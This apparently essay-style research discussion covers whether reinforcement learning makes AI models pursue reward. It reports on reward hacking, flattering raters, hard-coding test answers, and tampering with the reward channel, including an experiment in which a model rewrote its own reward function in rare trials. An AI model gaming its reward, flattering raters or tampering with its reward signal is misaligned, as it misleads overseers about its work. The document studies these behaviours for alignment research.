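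Turner also answers the argument that training will produce agents that pursue reward because it selects agents for high reward. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the learning rule. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who pursue it above all else. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward.

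Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thinks the comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren and further selection would probably strengthen it. The example of the red object is more clearly limited, because it works only while reward and redness always occur together, and in practice they often would not.

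### A parameter for caring about reward

Wei Dai, another commenter, described how an agent might come to pursue reward. Suppose the agent can see its reward as one of its inputs. If it is curious, it would notice this number and find that its behaviour affects it. At some point it might ask itself whether trying to increase the number would be good or bad. Even if it answered "bad", a small change that made it more likely to answer "good" would raise its future reward, so training would push it towards answering "good".

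The reply was that if the agent never answers "good", no sampled update favours that answer. Another commenter objected that this treats the answer as a separate action. Suppose one of the network's parameters controls how much the agent cares about reward. The agent uses that parameter in every decision, so the parameter would have a gradient even if the agent had never deliberately tried to increase its reward.

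A small calculation shows what each side gets right. Give an agent a prediction $\hat r_a$ of the reward for each action, a habit strength $h_a$ for each action, and one weight $w$ for how much predicted reward affects its choices:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{h_a + w\hat r_a}}{\sum_c e^{h_c + w\hat r_c}}$$

The exact gradient on $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,(\mu_a - J)\,\hat r_a$$

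which is the covariance between actual and predicted rewards over the actions the policy takes. It is positive whenever the policy's better actions are also the ones with higher predictions.

Suppose button A gives a reward of 1, button B gives 10, and a dud button gives 0. The agent presses A about 70 per cent of the time, the dud about 30 per cent of the time, and B once in a million tries. If its predictions are correct, the gradient on $w$ is about 0.21, nearly all of it from the comparison between A and the dud, so $w$ can rise without the agent pressing B. Each increase of 1 in $w$ adds 10 to B's logit and only 1 to A's. If the habit strengths stay the same, raising $w$ by 1 increases B's probability from one in a million to about 1 per cent, and raising $w$ by 2 increases it to about 99 per cent.

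So the objection is correct for an agent of this kind. Practice with ordinary rewards could teach it to follow its predictions, which could then lead it to an action it has never taken. But something other than this practice had to produce the prediction of 10 for B. If the agent predicted 0 for B, raising $w$ would make B less likely. The commenter who raised the objection accepted this, saying that an agent doesn't learn which actions bring reward by caring more about reward.

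Turner answered that the objection assumes most of what it needs to show, because it starts with a network that a small change would make pursue reward. He doubted that newly initialised networks are like this. He also argued that training would strengthen simpler habits first. An agent that grabs and licks a lollipop whenever it sees one already gets the reward, so caring about reward would add little.

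The formula also supports his point here. If the agent already presses A 99.9 per cent of the time from habit, the gradient on $w$ falls from 0.21 to about 0.001. Training can still raise $w$, but about 210 times more slowly at first. So $w$ gets a stronger push if the agent can predict rewards before habits have removed most of its mistakes.

This part of the disagreement depends on what the network has already learned when reinforcement learning starts. Turner wrote in his 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. By then, such models have been trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading, so the assumption he doubted for new networks is more plausible for them.

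### Small, frequent gaps between reward and task

Christiano's main objection was that an agent may not have to try anything unusual before it learns to pay attention to reward. No reward function matches the intended task perfectly. If people rate a model's answers, the model could score slightly higher on almost every question by considering what will get a high rating rather than only what is most helpful. An agent that understands its situation would sometimes reason this way, and the update would reinforce that reasoning.

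The formula for escape times shows how much frequency matters. Suppose an agent initially considers the ratings in 5 per cent of its attempts and gains an average of 0.02 by doing so. Under the exact gradient, this reasoning would appear in half of all attempts after about 620 units of time. An attempt to seize the reward button that would earn 10 more than the usual behaviour, but starts with a probability of one in a billion, would take about 50 million units to become that frequent, even though its advantage is 500 times larger.

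Christiano also compared the agent with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He asked how GPT-3 got from statistical associations between words to their meanings if training can strengthen only the kinds of thinking a network already does. Turner replied that GPT-3 had learned from labels, which a reinforcement learner doesn't get. But his reply doesn't answer the point about small gaps, because when the gaps are small, the agent does sample the reasoning that gets more reward.

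Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thought that incomplete exploration was central. He argued that early in training, completing the task and getting the reward may nearly always go together. The agent could then come to value the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. If it mostly values the task and can foresee how new experiences would change it, it might avoid situations where task and reward don't go together. A person might likewise refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to end up craving it.

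More random exploration would help an agent that has missed the high-reward action only by chance. A foresighted agent avoids the action by choice, so its probability of taking it may stay low however long training lasts.

Turner illustrated this with an agent that had learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and could now get a blueberry worth 100. If it foresaw that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, it might stay away. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and that a typical planning algorithm would choose the blueberry. The reply was that an agent can predict the reward correctly and still choose using a learned value function that favours raspberries. Foresight could therefore lead the agent to the blueberry or away from it, depending on whether it uses its predictions to maximise reward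 or to pursue what it already values.

Christiano accepted that avoidance was plausible if the task and the reward matched almost perfectly except in rare, extreme cases, such as the agent taking complete control of the reward. He thought it much less plausible if the two differed slightly everywhere. An agent can't avoid every question on which the raters are slightly wrong, as it could avoid a single dangerous drug. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but said they might not be. *Regularization*, for example, penalises some kinds of policy regardless of their reward, so it could favour a policy with slightly lower reward.

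Their positions are therefore closer than they appear. Incomplete exploration can keep an agent from learning about a rare, very large reward, but it does little to stop the agent from learning to exploit a small advantage present in nearly every rollout. How far attention to ratings would then generalise to more extreme behaviour is a separate question.

### When reward-seeking reasoning spreads

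*Physics of RL* (2026) models part of this debate mathematically. It loosely defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that habitually reasons about wanting to get reward, in many environments, and acts on that reasoning. Training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, because a model could in principle get perfect scores by memorising the right action for every training problem, without representing the idea of reward.

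The model sorts rollouts into those that contain reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. In each environment, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $s$ is the average reward when the model reasons this way, and $\ell$ is the average reward when it doesn't. *Physics of RL* calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill and $\ell$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another. The difference $s - \ell$ is the *skill gap*.

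Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. When $p$ is small, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that local habits are slow to close, or by starting level and improving fast enough to get ahead with little practice.

When training covers many environments, transfer also matters. If reasoning about the grader helps with a programming problem, the update may also make such reasoning more likely on a mathematics problem, whereas a trick for one programming task probably won't transfer. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided reward-seeking starts with a skill advantage and transfers well.

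A simplified calculation with the exact gradient shows why. If $p$ depends on a single log-odds parameter, the gradient is $p(1-p)(s-\ell)$, and while $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate equal to the skill gap, $s-\ell$. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and lasts for 1,000 units of time before local habits close it. In one environment, $1/p$ then falls by 500. Reward-seeking takes over if its starting probability is above about 1 in 500. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, its probability only doubles, to 1 in 500, before the gap closes.

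Now suppose there are $N$ such environments, reward-seeking reasoning transfers fully between them and local skills don't transfer at all. The push on $p$ is $N$ times as strong, so the number of environments needed is about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{500\,p}$$

Two environments are enough if the starting probability is 1 in 1,000, but it takes about 2,000 if the probability is 1 in a million. If local skills transferred just as fully, the model would learn them $N$ times faster, the gap would close $N$ times sooner, and the extra environments would make no difference.

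*Physics of RL* plots the number of environments needed against the starting probability, with both on logarithmic scales, and finds a roughly straight line. This formula gives the same result. The paper's simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another showed a similar pattern.

These equations use the expected update, but an agent that learns from samples has to produce some reward-seeking reasoning before training can reinforce it. Varied training also makes this more likely if it brings more rollouts. With 2,000 environments and 1,000 rollouts in each, a kind of reasoning with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given rollout has about an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once. But one appearance may not be enough for it to start spreading.

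The other assumptions are also strong. The model treats reward-seeking as all or nothing and assumes that local skill, learned without thinking about reward, doesn't improve performance when thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* notes that this is probably unrealistic, and that reward-seeking would win more easily if local skill did carry over. The model also doesn't account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. One commenter suggested that this reasoning wouldn't be worthwhile if reward-seeking relied on local skill in every environment anyway.

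Nobody has yet measured whether real training follows these equations. *Physics of RL* proposes to test them by training small language models with known skill gaps and starting probabilities. It also reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged without anyone deliberately introducing it, so its starting probability isn't always too low for RL to reinforce it. But we can't tell from this which of the quantities in the equations was responsible.

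### Exploring actions and exploring motives

A model can take the same actions in two rollouts for different reasons. It might fix a bug after reasoning about what the user needs or about what the grader checks. If both lines of reasoning produce the same code, they get the same reward. A 2026 proposal by AI safety researchers therefore separates *action exploration* (variety in what a model does) from *motivation exploration* (variety in why it does it). The researchers use "motives" to mean high-level patterns in the network that affect its behaviour across many situations, and they make no claim about feelings.

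When two motives earn equal reward, a counterfactual reward argument can't predict which one training will produce. But Geodesic proves that under the exact gradient, if two behaviours are tied for the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead over the other. Their advantages are equal, so the more common behaviour gets the larger push.

For example, suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts succeed and come from an intention to help the user, 10 per cent succeed and come from an intention to get a high score, and 70 per cent fail. By the time training has reduced failures to 1 per cent, the intention to help accounts for about 92 per cent of attempts and the intention to score well for about 7 per cent, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 1 to roughly 14 to 1. If the two motives' starting shares had been swapped, their final shares would be swapped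 too, but the rewards during training would have been identical.

The difference can show up later in situations that training didn't cover. In Geodesic's simulations, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking succeeded equally often on the training tasks but led to different behavior elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had the same success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with mostly aligned thinking behaved well in the new situations. The simulations use a simple formula, and Geodesic warns that they don't prove language models learn this way.

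According to the 2026 proposal, keeping a model away from a high-reward action means working against the reward, but influencing which of two equally rewarded motives it explores does not. Developers could influence this exploration with prompts, by discarding rollouts with unwanted reasoning, or by adjusting the network's internal activity during training. Some results fit the idea. In Anthropic's research on reward hacking, changing how the prompt described the hack changed how training affected the model's behaviour elsewhere, even though the model still hacked in training.

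The proposal acknowledges that this evidence doesn't separate the effect of motives from that of actions or other mechanisms. Developers can also see only the reasons a model writes down, and rewarding or filtering those might change what the model says about itself without changing what drives its behaviour. Motives that look equally good may also earn different amounts of reward. If the grader has flaws, a model that thinks about the grader will sometimes find them and earn more reward, which is the skill gap described in *Physics of RL*.

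### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking is now common in language models, and many readers asked Turner whether this had proved his essay wrong. In December 2025 he replied that the term covers two things. In *specification gaming*, the model meets the task's scoring criteria in an unintended way, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its code. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. His essay was about reward optimisation, and he argues that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming.

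Arguments from what training would reward should distinguish actions a model samples from actions it never tries. Writing the test answers into a program is an ordinary programming action that a model may well sample, and it earns reward immediately. Models would therefore be expected to learn it even if training reinforces only the actions they sample, so it doesn't show that training also finds high-reward actions that models never sample.

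But behaviour alone often can't show which kind of hacking is happening. A model may hard-code the answers from habit or to get as much reward as possible. Turner points out that even written reasoning such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous. It might be a loose way of saying "to do well", an imitation of how AI systems talk in the training text, a step toward some other goal, or evidence that the model values reward itself. The lack of clear cases of reward optimisation is also weaker evidence for his view than it might seem, because researchers have no reliable test for them.

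One of Turner's main pieces of evidence is a 2024 Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model by gradual steps toward changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which Turner reads as a sign that such systems don't care to tamper. That rate, about 0.00024 per trial, is close to the early exploit rate that EleutherAI measured. Two million rollouts at that rate would contain about 480 cases for training to reinforce. The result fits Turner's claim that tampering was not the model's main aim, but it doesn't show that tampering would stay rare if further training rewarded it.

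Turner has also dropped his argument that an agent forms other habits first and learns about reward too late for it to become the main goal. He now accepts that pretrained language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may imitate stories about clever AI systems that pursue reward.

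He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own. He says a published study would prove him wrong if it showed a system that chooses reward without task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructing the model to maximise reward or giving it demonstrations of doing so.

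### Two predictions compared

Readers can turn the missing premises into questions to ask before accepting a prediction about what training will produce. The table applies these questions to the two predictions at the start of this section, using invented numbers.

| Question | Flattering the raters | Seizing the reward channel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it earn more under the actual scoring? | Yes, 0.1 more per answer | Yes, 10 more if it works |
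| How often does the model do it now? | In 10% of answers | In one rollout in 10 billion |
| Do partial versions pay? | Yes | No |
| Does the update credit it? | Yes, over many prompts | Only after a complete success |
| Can it spread before training ends? | Yes, in about 660 updates | Almost certainly not from sampling alone |
| Could the model learn of it another way? | Yes, from pretraining text | Possibly, from text, planning or related exploits |

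When 10 per cent of answers are flattering, about 81 per cent of groups of 16 contain both flattering and plain answers, so nearly every batch compares the two. The model can also reach extreme flattery gradually, by adding a kind word, then agreeing with a doubtful opinion, then praising a weak essay, with a slightly higher rating each time. Under the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1, flattery would rise from 10 per cent of answers to half of them in about 660 updates.

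Credit assignment is the weakest step in this argument. A rating covers the whole answer, so one update reinforces the flattery together with everything else in it. Over thousands of prompts, the flattery recurs while the rest varies, so the reinforcement of flattery adds up. But if flattering answers also tend to contain more mistakes, and the raters notice, the lower ratings for mistakes could cancel the higher ratings for flattery. A developer can check this by comparing the ratings of flattering and plain answers of equal quality. Even if flattery spreads, that wouldn't show why the model flatters, since a habit of being agreeable and a plan to please the raters could produce the same answers.

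Suppose tampering with the reward channel takes five unusual steps, such as finding the program that records the reward and getting permission to change it, and that the model takes each step with probability 0.01. The probability of all five is one in 10 billion, so a run with two million rollouts has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a success. Raising the reward for success from 10 to a million doesn't change that chance. Rollouts that take only one or two of the steps have spent effort on something other than the task, so they are likely to score below average, and the update then makes those steps rarer.

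This answer depends on the environment. If a careless developer leaves the reward file open to editing, seizing the channel may take one step. If the model takes that step with probability 0.001 per rollout, two million rollouts would contain about 2,000 successes, and the prediction would be as well supported as the one about flattery. Smaller exploits that earn reward, such as editing a test, could also act as the missing partial steps. Anthropic tested a gradual route of this kind, and it led to tampering in rare cases.

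A model could also reach the reward channel without such practice if it has read how these systems work and uses that knowledge to plan. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the model would act on the plan, and the size of the reward doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that earlier training taught the model to act on its predictions of reward.
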